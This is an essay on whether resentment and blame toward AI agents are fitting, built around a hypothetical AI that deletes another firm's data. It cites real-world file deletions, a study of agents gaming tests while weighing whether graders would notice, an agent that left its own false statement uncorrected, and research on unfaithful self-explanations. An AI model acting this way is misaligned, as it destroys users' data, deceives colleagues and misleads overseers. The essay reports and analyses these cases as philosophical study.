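# Blaming AI systems: whether resentment toward them is fitting and what it does to human accountability

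## What it means for resentment or blame to be fitting

Blame is a response to someone who has done wrong, or seems to have, and resentment is the form it usually takes in the person who was wronged. Much of the philosophy on the subject grew out of debates about free will and concerns human wrongdoers. AI agents are systems that carry out tasks such as editing files or sending messages with little supervision. People who lose something through an agent's action sometimes get angry with the agent itself and not only with the people behind it. Whether that anger makes sense depends on what resentment is and what makes something a proper target of it.

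Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) wrote a short case of this kind for an experiment with mock jurors. Mr. V, who owns an online electronics store, suggested that he and his neighbour Mr. U, who owns a restaurant, save money by sharing a web server. V set up and managed the account, which had a single shared password, and stored both businesses' files there without labelling whose were whose. The hosting company emailed him twice to recommend its free backup feature and better labelling, but he acted on neither. U later gave the password to an AI system called GenAIZ and asked it to fix his restaurant's website, which had been slow all week, without mentioning V's files. GenAIZ found that the server was full. Because complaints about food deliveries need an answer within two days, it treated all ordering and delivery data more than a week old as irrelevant and deleted it without asking U. Most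 of the data belonged to the electronics store. V could not process pre-orders or repair claims for months and lost $100,000.

V is the victim, U is the user, and Z Inc. both developed and deployed GenAIZ. The researchers stipulate that none of the three meant any harm. They also stipulate that Z Inc. had no duty to check who owned the files on a server its user had opened up, though it could easily have built in a request for consent before deletion. Finally, they stipulate that U had no technical skills and that V had assured U that V would manage the server properly.

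Suppose V resents GenAIZ. If U had hired a freelance technician who did exactly the same thing, few people would find it odd for V to resent the technician, because someone who wipes business records without asking has not bothered to find out whose they are. The researchers write that GenAIZ "assumed" the data was irrelevant, a word that would also describe what a careless technician did. Even if the same description applies to both, it is unclear whether resentment is fitting toward both.

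### What resentment responds to

The usual starting point is P. F. Strawson's lecture *Freedom and Resentment* (1962). Strawson asked whether blame would be undermined if determinism were true, that is, if the past and the laws of nature fixed everything that happens, including human choices. He approached this through ordinary dealings between people. If someone treads on your hand by accident while trying to help you, it may hurt as much as if he had done it out of contempt, but you will not resent it in the same way, because the act shows a different attitude. Strawson called resentment, gratitude, forgiveness and similar responses reactive attitudes. He held that they respond to the quality of the other person's will, meaning the good will, ill will or indifference he shows in what he does.

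On this account, resentment rests on a demand for some degree of regard, and an injury looks at first like evidence that someone flouted that demand. People make the same demand on behalf of others, which gives rise to indignation, and of themselves, which gives rise to guilt. Hieronymi's *Freedom, Resentment, and the Metaphysics of Morals* sums this up by describing a reactive attitude as x's reaction to x's perception of, or beliefs about, the quality of y's will toward z. In resentment, x and z are the same person, in guilt x and y are, and in indignation all three differ. The difficulty with machines is that y must have a will, or something near enough to one, for there to be any quality to perceive.

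Not all anger fits the formula. Hieronymi's book counts frustration and disappointment among the objective attitudes, which involve no such perception. Tollon (2022), in *Responsibility gaps and the reactive attitudes*, describes getting angry with a phone that fails just as he is about to buy discounted running shoes. His anger is appropriate as frustration, because the phone's failure did thwart his goal, but wanting to retaliate against the phone would be absurd. V may be frustrated with GenAIZ as one is with a phone, and defending that frustration requires no theory of responsibility.

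Strawson contrasted the objective attitude with the participant attitude, the stance of someone involved in a relationship with the other. To take the objective attitude toward a person is to see him as something to manage, treat, train or perhaps avoid. It can include fear, pity and even some kinds of love, but not resentment or gratitude. Strawson thought one can fight or negotiate with a person seen this way, but only pretend to quarrel or reason with him. People can also take this stance toward ordinary adults for a while, as a rest from the strain of involvement or as an aid to policy. So V's ability to deal with GenAIZ as a thing to manage proves little about GenAIZ. The important cases are those in which something about the agent makes the participant attitude inappropriate.

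That brings in Strawson's distinction between two kinds of plea, which the philosopher Gary Watson later labelled excuses and exemptions. An excuse concerns the act. Tollon imagines a passenger who spills a drink on her neighbour because the plane hits turbulence. She showed no disregard, so resentment has nothing to respond to, though she remains someone her neighbour could resent on another occasion, for instance if she smirked and poured the drink on purpose. An exemption concerns the agent. A two-year-old might pour the drink with every sign of glee, and still the sensible response would be to move the cup. The child is not yet someone of whom one can demand regard. (Terminology varies: the philosopher Michael Smith, in *Gary Watson*, lists a child's failure to understand harm among the excuses.)

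Someone excused from blame can still be expected to respond to the harm. Tollon borrows Bernard Williams's example of a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. Nobody should blame him, yet people expect him to feel regret and to try to console the family. U may be in a similar position toward V.

It is easy to offer both an excuse and an exemption for a machine at once. Anyone who offers the excuse "It didn't know the files were V's" concedes that GenAIZ is the sort of thing that could have been at fault. "It's only software" is an exemption, and if it is sound, what GenAIZ knew is irrelevant. An exemption can also be partial. Strawson admitted that his opposition between the two attitudes was crude, and gave young children as the obvious intermediate case. Their parents can't take either attitude in its pure form, so they settle for a compromise that shifts as the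 child grows up.

### Fit, usefulness and permission

An emotion is fitting when its object has the features the emotion presents it as having. Fear presents its object as dangerous, so fear of something dangerous is fitting, to use an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility*. It is less settled how resentment presents its object, and the encyclopedia describes several proposals. Peter Graham holds that resentment involves the thought that the other person violated a moral requirement of respect. For Gideon Rosen, the thought is that the person showed an objectionable pattern of concern and deserves to suffer for it. For Jada Twedt Strabbing, it is that the person showed too little good will and could have shown more. Justin D'Arms and Daniel Jacobson doubt that fittingness generally depends on whether some thought is true, and speak of correct appraisal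 instead.

What V must show depends on the account of resentment. If resentment involves only the thought that someone disregarded him, he needs to show that the deletion expressed disregard. On Strabbing's account he must also show that GenAIZ could have acted with a better will, and on Rosen's that it deserves to suffer, which would seem to rule out anything that cannot suffer. This last requirement is the most doubtful. Strawson too tied resentment to a readiness to see the offender suffer, and Smith objects that people who reject retribution, as he does, would then be unable to hold anyone responsible. Watson's examples of Gandhi and Martin Luther King also count against the requirement, since both confronted their oppressors and made demands of them, apparently with little or no malice. The argument that resenting a machine cannot be fitting because machines cannot suffer therefore relies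 on the least supported part of the theory, and there are better arguments for that conclusion.

Whatever the exact content of resentment, whether it is fitting is a separate question from whether it does any good. Hooker (2024) uses the example of an evil demon who, out of vanity, threatens to torture everyone who fails to admire him. People would have excellent reason to get themselves to admire the demon, but that would not make him admirable. The same distinction applies to V's case. He may feel better after typing abuse at GenAIZ, or a sharp rebuke may make the agent more careful with the next deletion, but neither benefit is evidence that GenAIZ disregarded him. Resentment can also be fitting when it does no good.

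Some philosophers have tried to close this gap by how they define responsibility. For Moritz Schlick, writing in 1930, and J. J. C. Smart, in 1961, a responsible agent is roughly one whose conduct can be changed by incentives such as praise and blame. GenAIZ might well qualify, provided correction changes what it does. But this definition omits much of what people mean by blame. R. Jay Wallace objected that it leaves out the attitude, which is directed at what a particular agent has done, whereas a policy of useful blaming covers anyone the blame might influence. Such a policy may even recommend blaming a person known to be innocent. Strawson accepted that condemnation and punishment do some good in regulating behaviour, but said this was "not even the right sort of basis" for them.

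Whether resentment is morally permissible is a further question. D'Arms and Jacobson's *Rational Sentimentalism*, as summarised in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, allows that there may be reasons of fit to be amused by a racist joke and moral reasons not to be. To infer that the joke isn't funny because laughing at it is wrong is to commit what they call the moralistic fallacy. The same mistake is possible with resentment. Suppose U did show V some disregard by handing over the password without mentioning the other files. V's resentment would then fit, but V had ignored two emails about backups, so it might be unfair of him to berate U about care. V's own record affects whether he may voice the complaint, but not whether U was careless of him. Conversely, even if shouting at GenAIZ wrongs nobody, resentment toward it may still be unfitting.

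A person can resent something while knowing that it did no wrong. Smith gives the example of parents whose child ran in front of a careful driver. They may resent the driver even though they know he was not at fault. Smith suggests this is because resentment involves a thought that can persist even when the person does not believe it. V could resent GenAIZ in the same way. That resentment would be understandable, but it would carry no weight as a judgement on the system.

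### Three senses of responsibility

GenAIZ clearly caused the loss, and in that sense it is responsible, just as a toddler is responsible for pulling down a vase. Moral responsibility requires more than causing harm, and philosophers distinguish different kinds of it because people expect different things of an agent when they call it responsible.

Watson drew the first of these divisions, between attributability and accountability. *The Good, the Bad and the Blameworthy*, by Levy, explains that an action is attributable to an agent if it expresses who she is and where she stands on questions of value. She is accountable for it if others could fairly sanction her for it. David Shoemaker added answerability and, as Tollon explains, paired each sense with its own emotions. Attributability goes with admiration and disdain, which respond to character. A normally considerate man who snaps at his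 partner after weeks of strain at work does not earn disdain, because the outburst does not reflect what he cares about. Answerability goes with pride and regret and concerns the quality of someone's judgement, meaning whether she can give her reasons and whether they were good ones. Accountability goes with resentment and indignation, which respond to regard, or how far the agent took other people's interests into account.

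One customer might think the freelance technician careless, and another might want to know why he set the limit at a week. V wants him to face what he did to V's business. One of these three responses can be fitting when another is not. Shoemaker's example is the psychopath. People despise him and expect him to explain himself, even when they accept that someone who can't grasp why cruelty is wrong is not a proper target for resentment. Some philosophers think this division goes too far and treat all three responses as matters of answerability.

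Resentment presupposes accountability. It involves demanding something of the offender and possibly treating him worse, which is why Watson thought it raises questions of fairness that a judgement of character alone does not. Tollon, following Shoemaker, adds that resentment is confrontational: the injured party should be able to say why he feels wronged, and the offender should be able to understand that he did wrong. Evidence for one of the other senses of responsibility therefore does not by itself justify resentment. If GenAIZ gave a clear account of why it chose those files, that would bear on whether it is answerable, but would not settle whether it could ever have given weight to V's interests.

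### Does the practice decide, or the facts about the agent?

Nearly everyone in this debate can accept that an agent is responsible for an act if and only if it is appropriate to hold the agent responsible for it. Kubala (2025), in *Aesthetic Reactive Attitudes and Artistic Responsibility*, points out that the disagreement is over whether agents are responsible because it is appropriate to hold them responsible, or the reverse. A "strong" Strawsonian, in Kubala's terms, says that responsibility is a social matter with no deep metaphysical facts beneath it. A "weak" Strawsonian says only that a theory of responsibility must take some account of how people actually respond to each other. Opponents of both views start from the agent and say our responses are correct when they track what the agent is like.

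The strong view has a basis in Strawson's text. He wrote that the general framework of reactive attitudes comes with human society and neither needs nor permits an outside justification. Watson accordingly read him as saying that we have to understand being responsible through the practice of holding people responsible, rather than as the reason we do so. John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza objected that this would put a group's habits of blame beyond criticism simply because they are that group's habits. *Who is responsible?* (2025) reports a more specific worry from Kate Manne, that reactive attitudes often follow imbalances of power and police the behaviour of vulnerable groups. Wallace, by contrast, finds it hard to make sense of facts about responsibility that are wholly independent of our practices, and he looks for the standard within them, in a commitment to fairness. McGeer (2014)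 finds an "avowedly consequentialist" strand in Strawson's defence of the practice, so there is no agreed reading of what justifies the framework.

Smith explains responsibility in the opposite direction. On his account, someone is responsible for a harm when he had decisive reason not to cause it and had the capacity to control himself but failed to exercise it. Roughly, he had that capacity if he succeeds in controlling himself in possible situations close to the actual one. Holding him responsible is correct when these conditions are met and incorrect otherwise, regardless of how other people feel.

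The two approaches call for different evidence about a machine. On Smith's, one would investigate the system itself. One could run GenAIZ many times on servers slightly different from V's and count how often it asks before deleting, a test nobody can run on a technician. Frequent asking would show that the system can ask, but the capacity at issue is asking because the files might matter to someone, which is harder to establish. On the practice-based approach, one would examine dealings between people and the system to see whether complaint, apology and the repair of trust have any real place in them, and whether it would be fair to hold the system to a demand. Watson calls the limit "the boundaries of intelligible moral address". If a future society routinely dealt with its AI agents in this way, a strong Strawsonian might conclude that the agents had become responsible, whereas Smith would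 have to say that everyone was mistaken if the agents lacked the capacity.

In a single case such as V's, the two approaches differ less than this suggests. Strawson left endless room for criticism inside the practice, which includes the distinction between excuses and exemptions. Even on his view, then, a survey showing that most users resent GenAIZ would not make their resentment fitting, because one could still ask whether GenAIZ is among the agents the practice itself exempts. Both approaches need an answer to that question, though they may base it on different grounds.

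### The order of questions

When judging V's resentment, it helps to ask these questions in this order, because some answers make later questions unnecessary.

1. What does V feel, and toward whom? If he is frustrated at a product that failed him, there is nothing further to settle about GenAIZ's responsibility.
2. If it is resentment, is GenAIZ the kind of agent of which anyone can demand regard? Exemption comes before excuse, since "it didn't realise" is a defence only for something that might have been at fault. The judge should also say whether the answer rests on the system's capacities or on its place in human dealings.
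3. If GenAIZ is not wholly exempt, did the deletion show disregard for V, or does ignorance, accident or necessity explain it?
4. Would expressing the resentment do any good, and would it be fair to whoever bears the effects? This question survives even when the resentment does not fit, because there can be reasons to voice an unfitting attitude.
5. What do the second and third questions yield for U, for Z Inc. and for V himself? Nothing in the case suggests that U is exempt, so for him the inquiry starts with excuses. Finding GenAIZ exempt clears none of them, and it does not by itself show a responsibility gap, a harm for which nobody can justly be held responsible.

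## Checking whether an AI system should be exempt from blame

An AI agent that has destroyed someone's files will sometimes accept the blame. According to Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus*, an agent running on Anthropic's model Claude was asked to renumber pages and deleted a law professor's syllabus and a year of lecture notes. It then wrote, "You're right to be angry. I deleted your files through my own carelessness." *'I broke something'* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported another apology, from an agent that had deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds.

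Suppose GenAIZ sends V a message like the law professor's. If the freelance technician had sent it, it would almost settle that he isn't exempt from blame, because V can plainly resent a man who sees that he was careless and that V is entitled to be angry about it. Whether the message settles anything about GenAIZ depends on what an agent needs to be open to blame, and on how strong the message is as evidence that GenAIZ has it.

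### Tollon's argument

Tollon argues that no present AI system is a fitting target of reactive attitudes. His reasoning has four steps.

1. A reactive attitude fits an agent only if the agent has the capacity that the matching sense of responsibility presupposes.
2. Attributability presupposes a character, answerability presupposes judgement, and accountability presupposes regard for others.
3. Present AI systems have no character, judgement or regard.
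4. They are therefore exempt in all three senses, and the objective attitude is the right one to take toward them.

The third step needs the most defence. On attributability, Tollon says that machines do not care about anything, and that whatever values a system seems to stand for come from the people who designed and deployed it. Disdain for the system is then as confused as suspecting a car of refusing to start out of spite. On answerability, he says that a diagnostic program may be able to explain its recommendation by showing a doctor which inputs led to it, but to justify the recommendation, it would have to appeal to standards outside itself. Tollon thinks no program can do that, so there is no judgement whose quality anyone could assess. On accountability, he says that AI systems can neither weigh interests nor take up the point of view of the person they harmed, which puts them in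 the same position as the psychopath. He adds that no AI system is conscious yet, but leaves open whether one could be.

Tollon accepts that machines can give a more limited kind of answer, which the philosopher Daniel Tigard calls technological answerability. A streaming service could tell a viewer that it recommended a show because of her viewing history or a sponsorship deal. That might satisfy her without making the service responsible for anything. He warns that companies could use satisfying answers to gloss over ethical problems in a design.

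Resentment is tied to accountability, so Tollon needs only the accountability part of his argument to show that V's resentment is unfitting. The part about answerability is the most outdated. He had in mind recommendation systems, self-driving cars and diagnostic tools, none of which could discuss its output with a user. In 2026, an agent built on a language model will justify a deletion when asked, citing deadlines, storage limits and what the user would have wanted. But it cannot reliably explain what caused the deletion, which is the part of answerability Tollon thought machines could manage.

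In *Robots, Autonomy, and Responsibility* (2016), Hakli and Mäkelä describe a pattern that Tollon's argument follows. A philosopher picks a capacity, says that responsibility requires it and observes that robots lack it. Roboticists reply that they will build it into the next generation. Hakli and Mäkelä list two dozen such capacities, from planning to empathy, but do not claim that the list gives necessary or sufficient conditions for responsibility. So one has to ask why responsibility would require a given capacity before asking whether a machine has it.

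In *Strawson's take on responsibility applied to AI*, Cromzigt (2016) prefers to drop the checklist of capacities. She argues that nobody can verify that even a human being is the uncaused source of her own decisions, so it makes little sense to test machines for this. She asks instead whether a community would accept the machine as a member, which she thinks depends on whether people see it as able to learn from blame. But a dog learns from scolding, and a spam filter adjusts when a user marks its mistakes. Ruling out the spam filter requires saying what kind of learning counts, and that brings the capacities back. Cromzigt also notes that people blame their cars and the weather, so their willingness to blame something is a poor guide to whether it belongs in the community.

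### Grasping moral reasons and acting on them

Wallace, in *Responsibility and the Moral Sentiments* (1994), held that it is fair to hold someone to a moral demand only if she has the general powers to grasp and apply moral reasons and to govern her conduct by them. Without these powers she could comply only by luck or out of fear, and blaming her would penalise her for failing to do something she was not able to do. A two-year-old can learn that pulling at a vase brings a scolding without understanding why the vase matters to anyone. Psychopaths are a harder case because many can recite the rules and control themselves when it suits them, but they seem not to treat another person's interests as a reason for anything.

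Because the powers are general, a person can fail to use them on one occasion and still have them. A thief who knows that stealing is wrong has both powers but fails to use them, which is why people blame him.

Language-model agents now do well on the first power, at least when the norm is plain. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) examined agents that cheated by satisfying a test in a way that conflicted with their specification. In 454 of 467 cheating episodes, both judges found that the agent's reasoning recognised the conflict. In 161 the agent called its own approach a hack, hardcoding or cheating, and in 163 it considered whether a grader, reviewer or auditor would notice. These agents seem closer to competent adults who cut corners than to toddlers, so ignorance of the rules is a poor defence of them.

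The evidence on the second power, self-government, is thinner. The figures cover only episodes in which the agent cheated, so they don't measure how often agents saw the same opportunity and held back, which would be evidence of self-government. The norm was also a task specification, which an agent could follow without any understanding of morality. Adding a cue about an auditor changed what some agents thought about more than what they did, and led them to prepare a justification for the reviewer, which counts somewhat against them.

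*Trilemma* (2026) describes an episode in which the norm at issue was honesty. Agents acting for several employees were deciding who would take which task. Alice's agent, which ran on a DeepSeek model, wrote that she had never done a staged rollout (a release of software in steps), although Alice had said she had done two. In its next step, the agent noted that it had "posted a false statement to the channel". It considered correcting the statement publicly but left it standing because it was useful. Dan, another participant, later cited it as a reason not to give Alice the task. One episode cannot show how often agents do this, but a colleague would naturally resent a person who did the same.

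Hakli and Mäkelä wondered whether robots might fall short of moral agency by being too consistent, since morality matters to people partly because they struggle to live up to it. AI agents now behave inconsistently, so they don't fall short in that way. Taken at face value, this evidence weakens the case for exempting them as beings that can't recognise a norm, but it remains uncertain whether recognising a norm ever governs what they do. The evidence also relies on the agents' written reasoning, which there are separate reasons to treat with caution.

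### Whether explanations match causes

An explanation is faithful if it reflects what produced the output. Researchers test this by planting a hint about the answer in a question and checking whether the model's explanation mentions it. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of the field, reports that models used such hints but only a minority of their reasoning traces mentioned them.

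*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) gives three reasons to expect this. Language models lack access to the processes that generate their outputs. Asking for an explanation can alter the decision it is meant to explain. And a model may produce a coherent but misleading rationale because it tends to please the user or make things up. According to *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026), even models that had correctly identified what influenced a decision struggled to mention it in their explanations.

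However, the claim that models have no access to their own workings is too strong. In a 2025 experiment, Jack Lindsey inserted the internal pattern for a concept into a model's processing and asked whether it noticed anything. When the concept was text in capitals, the model could report something "overly intense". *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) uses Lindsey's strict definition of introspection, which requires that a report be accurate, depend causally on the state it describes, not come from reading the model's own earlier output, and arise from a representation of that state. The study found support for a causal link between the inserted pattern and the report.

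Accuracy alone would not establish such a link. A man who knows he has had a bad day might correctly say that his blood pressure is high without sensing it. In *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection*, Tang, Kim and colleagues (2026) use the term "causal bypass" for the equivalent in a model, where the report relies on signals that correlate with the internal state but have no causal connection to it. Ordinary training on correct reports produced bypass. Training the model to report values that the researchers had deliberately altered made its reports more accurate, especially on unfamiliar data. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) draws a similar lesson from earlier work. Models that learn to predict their own behaviour predict it more accurately than other models do, but in a study of judgements about language, the apparent advantage of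 self-report came largely from similarity between models.

*An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) tested whether models' edits to an input changed their own predictions. Larger models succeeded more often, with a correlation of 0.87 between size and success.

An explanation can also sound insightful without improving later judgement. Lee (2026), in *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, asked six models to match three handwritten answers about happiness to writers aged 17, 28 and 45, then told them who wrote each one. One model named its own stereotyping in 68 of 114 explanations. In separate sessions with no background information, the same model had the lowest accuracy of the six and the highest confidence. Three texts are too few to show how common this is.

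In classic experiments that Nisbett and Wilson reviewed in 1977, people confidently gave reasons for their choices that were demonstrably not the causes, yet nobody concludes that people need not answer for what they do. So unfaithful explanations cannot exempt GenAIZ on their own, and Tollon's claim that machines can offer only technical explanations is no longer true. But anyone who relies on GenAIZ's account should check it. If its stated reason for deleting the records is that complaints expire after two days, an investigator can rerun the task with a thirty-day limit, or with V's name on the files, and see whether the deletion changes. If nothing changes, the stated reason probably was not the real one.

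### Understanding a demand

Watson sees resentment as a form of moral address, which makes sense only if the person addressed could understand it. Darwall develops the idea in *The Second-Person Standpoint* (2006) with the example of a man standing on your foot. You could point out that your foot hurts, which gives anyone who cares about pain a reason to help. Or you could demand that he move, because it is your foot and he has no right to stand on it. In making the demand, you assume that he can recognise your authority to make it and hold himself to it. Someone who steps off only to avoid a scene has complied without doing either, and a psychopath may only ever comply in this way.

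An agent that writes "You're right to be angry" has at least given the right reply. A defender of AI responsibility can add that we can judge other people's understanding only by what they say and do. If an agent apologises when it is at fault and not otherwise, and then acts differently, it is fair to ask what more understanding would require.

In *From Apology to Action*, Ufeoshi, Di Stefano and colleagues (2026) tested something close to this with the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. They told two copies of the same model how a round had ended. Each copy decided whether to apologise, saw the other's decision and message, and then chose whether to cooperate in the next round.

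GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro almost always apologised after defecting and rarely otherwise. Mistral Large 3 apologised even when it had cooperated and the other copy had defected. In all 30 such trials without information about an earlier round, it apologised and both copies then defected. Claude Opus 4.8 fell in between, and sometimes apologised after both sides had cooperated. Ufeoshi and colleagues found the following approximate rates of cooperation in the next round.

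| Model | After defecting alone and apologising | After both defected, with apology | After both defected, without apology |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 96% | 100% | too few cases |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99% | 99% | too few cases |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 73% | 79% | 51% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 48% | 49% | 94% |

Claude cooperated 41% of the time when it had defected alone and did not apologise, so its apologies were associated with better conduct. Mistral's apologies after mutual defection were associated with worse conduct. Whether an apology is informative therefore depends on which model issued it. Because the models chose when to apologise, the figures do not show that apologising affected their conduct.

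For V, the design of the experiment matters more than the differences between models. The prompt told the model that it had defected, and the model made its next choice straight afterwards, with the apology in view. An agent that apologises to V on Monday may start on another customer's server on Tuesday with no trace of the exchange, unless someone has stored it or changed the system, whereas a technician who apologised sincerely would remember the lesson. The experiment weakens the claim that an AI apology never has anything to do with fault or later conduct. But it does not show whether the models meet Darwall's condition, because a system that has learned that cooperation usually follows an apology would behave in the same way whether or not it recognised anyone's authority to demand better.

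### Guilt and care

Some philosophers think an agent without feelings can't grasp a moral demand. Hakli and Mäkelä cite Raffaele Rodogno, who holds that understanding that something is wrong partly consists in having certain justified moral sentiments. An agent must therefore have feelings and know when they are appropriate. The two standard comparison cases each fall short on one of these requirements. Small children have plenty of feeling but little idea of when guilt is called for, while psychopaths often know when other people would feel guilty but feel little themselves. A language-model agent is closer to the psychopath, since it can discuss norms fluently but gives no clear sign of feeling anything.

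The best reply is that caring about people does not require a particular emotional life. Jeanette Kennett argued in 2002 that some autistic people who find it hard to sense what others feel are conscientious moral agents, because they care about acting on good reasons and work out what those reasons require. If that is right, an agent might show regard by consistently giving weight to other people's interests, even when this means giving something up and nobody has asked it to.

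Apologies are poor evidence of this. Mistral apologised for being cheated, which would be an odd expression of guilt, and the agent in *Trilemma* noticed a falsehood but did not feel enough pressure, if any, to correct it. Willingness to accept a loss would be better evidence. In a second experiment, Ufeoshi and colleagues let an apologising model take on some of the other copy's penalty. When only one side had defected, apologies with compensation from GPT-5.5 and Gemini preceded mutual cooperation, while those from Claude and Mistral did not. But the penalties were points in a game, and taking them on did the models no harm outside it.

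So an AI system can still be exempted from blame for lacking guilt, because there is no good evidence that it feels any. The case for exempting it for lacking care is weaker if caring can consist in how an agent weighs interests. Showing that a system cares in this sense would require evidence that it weighs interests the same way across many situations, and that this weighting doesn't just depend on its instructions or the chance of being caught.

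### Consciousness

Kenneth Himma argued in 2009 that only a conscious being can be a moral agent, because praise and blame make sense only toward something that can experience them. Sparrow's argument about punishment, which concerns whom people can fairly blame, also depends on the capacity to suffer. If the target of blame must be able to feel it, GenAIZ is exempt unless it is conscious. That requirement is as disputable as the view that resentment includes a wish to see the offender suffer.

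One might also argue that an agent can regard V's interests properly only if it can appreciate what it is like to lose months of work, which requires having experiences of its own. But people resent companies, and hardly anyone thinks that a company has experiences beyond those of its staff. Philip Pettit has argued that a well-organised company can be fit to be held responsible in its own right. The comparison supports blaming GenAIZ less than it seems to, because a company has conscious members who can appreciate what V lost and change course, and GenAIZ has none.

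The introspection experiments test whether a system's reports depend on its internal states, which leaves open whether it feels anything. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* describes its result as support for a functional interpretation, and a system could monitor its own states in that sense without feeling. Apologies don't settle the question either, since a model trained on human writing would produce them whether or not it felt anything. Nobody has shown that any current system is conscious, so the exemption stands for anyone who accepts that resentment requires a conscious target. For anyone who rejects that requirement, a lack of consciousness is no reason to exempt GenAIZ.

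### Values of one's own

In contrast to the arguments so far, Hakli and Mäkelä grant that a robot could have every relevant capacity, including consciousness, emotions and the ability to reflect on values. They argue that it might still not be responsible because of how it acquired these capacities. They restated the argument in *Moral Responsibility of Robots and Hybrid Agents* (2019).

It draws on a thought experiment by the philosopher Alfred Mele. Ann is a philosopher who works twelve hours a day and loves it. Beth, an equally talented colleague, values many things above philosophy and has thought carefully about why. Their dean secretly hires psychologists and brainwashers, who replace Beth's values with Ann's. Beth now works as Ann does, enjoys it, and endorses her new life when she reflects on it. Mele concludes that Ann is autonomous and Beth is not. Their present psychology is alike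 in every relevant way, so he attributes the difference to their histories.

Mele's account also covers robots, which, unlike Beth, have no earlier values to lose. He calls a value or desire practically unsheddable if the agent cannot voluntarily bring about conditions that would let her get rid of it or greatly weaken it. Such a value or desire is compelled if the agent did not arrange to have it, even if a devil created the agent with it already in place. Hakli and Mäkelä apply this to learning robots, which need an initial objective, such as a reward function (a rule that scores the robot's behaviour). They treat that objective as a desire that engineers installed and the robot cannot shed. It guides everything the robot learns afterwards, so the robot's later values are not authentically its own either, however unpredictable they may be.

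It is hard to keep their account from applying to human beings too. Infants are born with hunger, attachment and an aversion to pain. They did not choose these drives and mostly cannot shed them, and the drives guide what they learn. Hakli and Mäkelä expect this objection and answer that the kind of determination matters, not the mere fact of it. But they also accept Mele's view that compulsion needs no agent behind it, so it is hard to see why engineering would count as compulsion and evolution would not. A later example of Mele's adds to the difficulty. A goddess assembles a zygote so that the man it becomes, Ernie, will perform a certain act thirty years later. Many philosophers who think responsibility is compatible with determinism accept that Ernie can be responsible, since he differs from anyone else in a deterministic world only in that somebody planned him.

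Language models also fit the description only loosely. A reward function scores a model during training, but the deployed model's resulting dispositions need not amount to a desire for reward. GenAIZ still cannot retrain itself out of a habit it has come to regret. Hakli and Mäkelä contrast robots with a soldier's son who becomes a mercenary, is sickened by the killing and ends up a peace activist. If GenAIZ can do nothing comparable, there is reason to doubt its autonomy because it cannot now revise its values, not because someone designed it. Evidence about apologies and explanations has no bearing on the historical claim. Engineered history is the weakest ground for exempting AI systems.

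### Applying the conditions to GenAIZ

Partial exemption extends beyond young children. In *Revisiting Response-Dependent Responsibility*, Carty (2025) discusses Strawson's remark that a psychoanalyst only half-suspends ordinary attitudes toward a patient. Carty is replying to Shawn Wang, who doubts that emotions are fine-grained enough to reflect small differences in responsibility. In Wang's example, Heru and Henry both steal from Ann. Heru is slightly less morally competent than Henry, but Ann's resentment could hardly reflect the difference. Carty responds that people do make such fine adjustments, as they do with children who gradually become responsible.

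A psychoanalyst's stance toward a patient is a better model for V's dealings with GenAIZ than a parent's stance toward a growing child. A parent's half-serious reproach is reasonable because the child will remember it and grow into someone who deserves a serious one. V has no such relationship with GenAIZ, and Z Inc. decides whether his complaint changes anything, so the parent model does not fit. A psychoanalyst suspends resentment only within limits. Similarly, V can ask GenAIZ for its reasons, test them, and expect it to respond to correction within the task, without resenting it.

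In the case described by Nguyen and colleagues, there is little reason not to exempt GenAIZ from accountability. It derived a cutoff from the deadline for food complaints, which shows that it can draw inferences. But nothing in the facts suggests that it could have treated another business's possible loss as a reason to stop, which is different from following a consent rule built in by Z Inc. An apology would add little unless GenAIZ's apologies depended on whether it was at fault and its later deletions changed in some way. On present evidence, V's resentment of GenAIZ is unfitting, though this judgement is provisional and applies only to this system. V can still call GenAIZ reckless to warn others about how it behaves, as he might with a badly designed tool.

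Repeated trials of the kind Smith's account calls for could change this. If GenAIZ asked about other people's files without being told to, even when no one would find out if it didn't, and kept doing so long after a single complaint, it would be hard to say that it could not govern itself by other people's interests. Someone who still wanted to exempt it would have to argue that resentment requires a target that is conscious or can feel guilt. If resentment requires neither, we would still have to ask whether this deletion showed disregard for V.

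## Checking whether an AI system's conduct shows ill will or disregard

V might deny that GenAIZ is exempt, on the grounds that resentment requires neither consciousness nor guilt in its target, or he could be dealing with a later system that meets whatever conditions GenAIZ fails. He would still have to show that the deletion expressed some attitude toward him, because losing data is not by itself evidence of disregard. In *How AI Systems Can Be Blameworthy*, Altehenger, Menges and Schulte (2024) argue in detail that a machine's conduct can express such an attitude. Their claim covers what they call realistic AI systems, which already exist or probably will soon, and the blame they defend is milder than resentment.

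### Two taxi drivers

Travis drives a taxi and cares only about profit. He has learned that obeying traffic rules usually pays, but that breaking them pays better when nobody is watching. One night he sees a man lying in a long, narrow lane. He has no room to drive round the man, and stopping or turning back would take time. His passengers are deep in conversation, so nobody will find out what he does, and he drives over the man.

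Tesber is a self-driving taxi in the same lane. Its main goal is also profit, and it has learned the same lesson about traffic rules. It monitors its passengers and surroundings and detects the man. It infers that hitting him is the most efficient option and runs him over.

Most people would call Travis ruthless. Altehenger and colleagues consider him blameworthy because he is indifferent to moral considerations, but Tesber seems just as indifferent. Anyone who blames only Travis has to explain how the two differ. An obvious suggestion is that "indifferent" describes Travis literally and Tesber only metaphorically, as when people call a storm merciless. Tollon would agree, since he thinks machines do not care about anything.

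Answering this takes more than showing that Tesber is an agent. The philosopher Christian List, whom Altehenger and colleagues cite as an ally, uses an undemanding definition of agency. In a 2021 article on group agency and AI, he counts something as an intentional agent if it has states that represent how things are, states that set its goals, and a capacity to act on its surroundings in pursuit of those goals. Companies, many animals and Tesber all qualify, and a thermostat comes close. *Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) defines free will as intentional agency together with choice between alternatives and causal control over the resulting actions, but holds that moral responsibility also requires a capacity for moral cognition.

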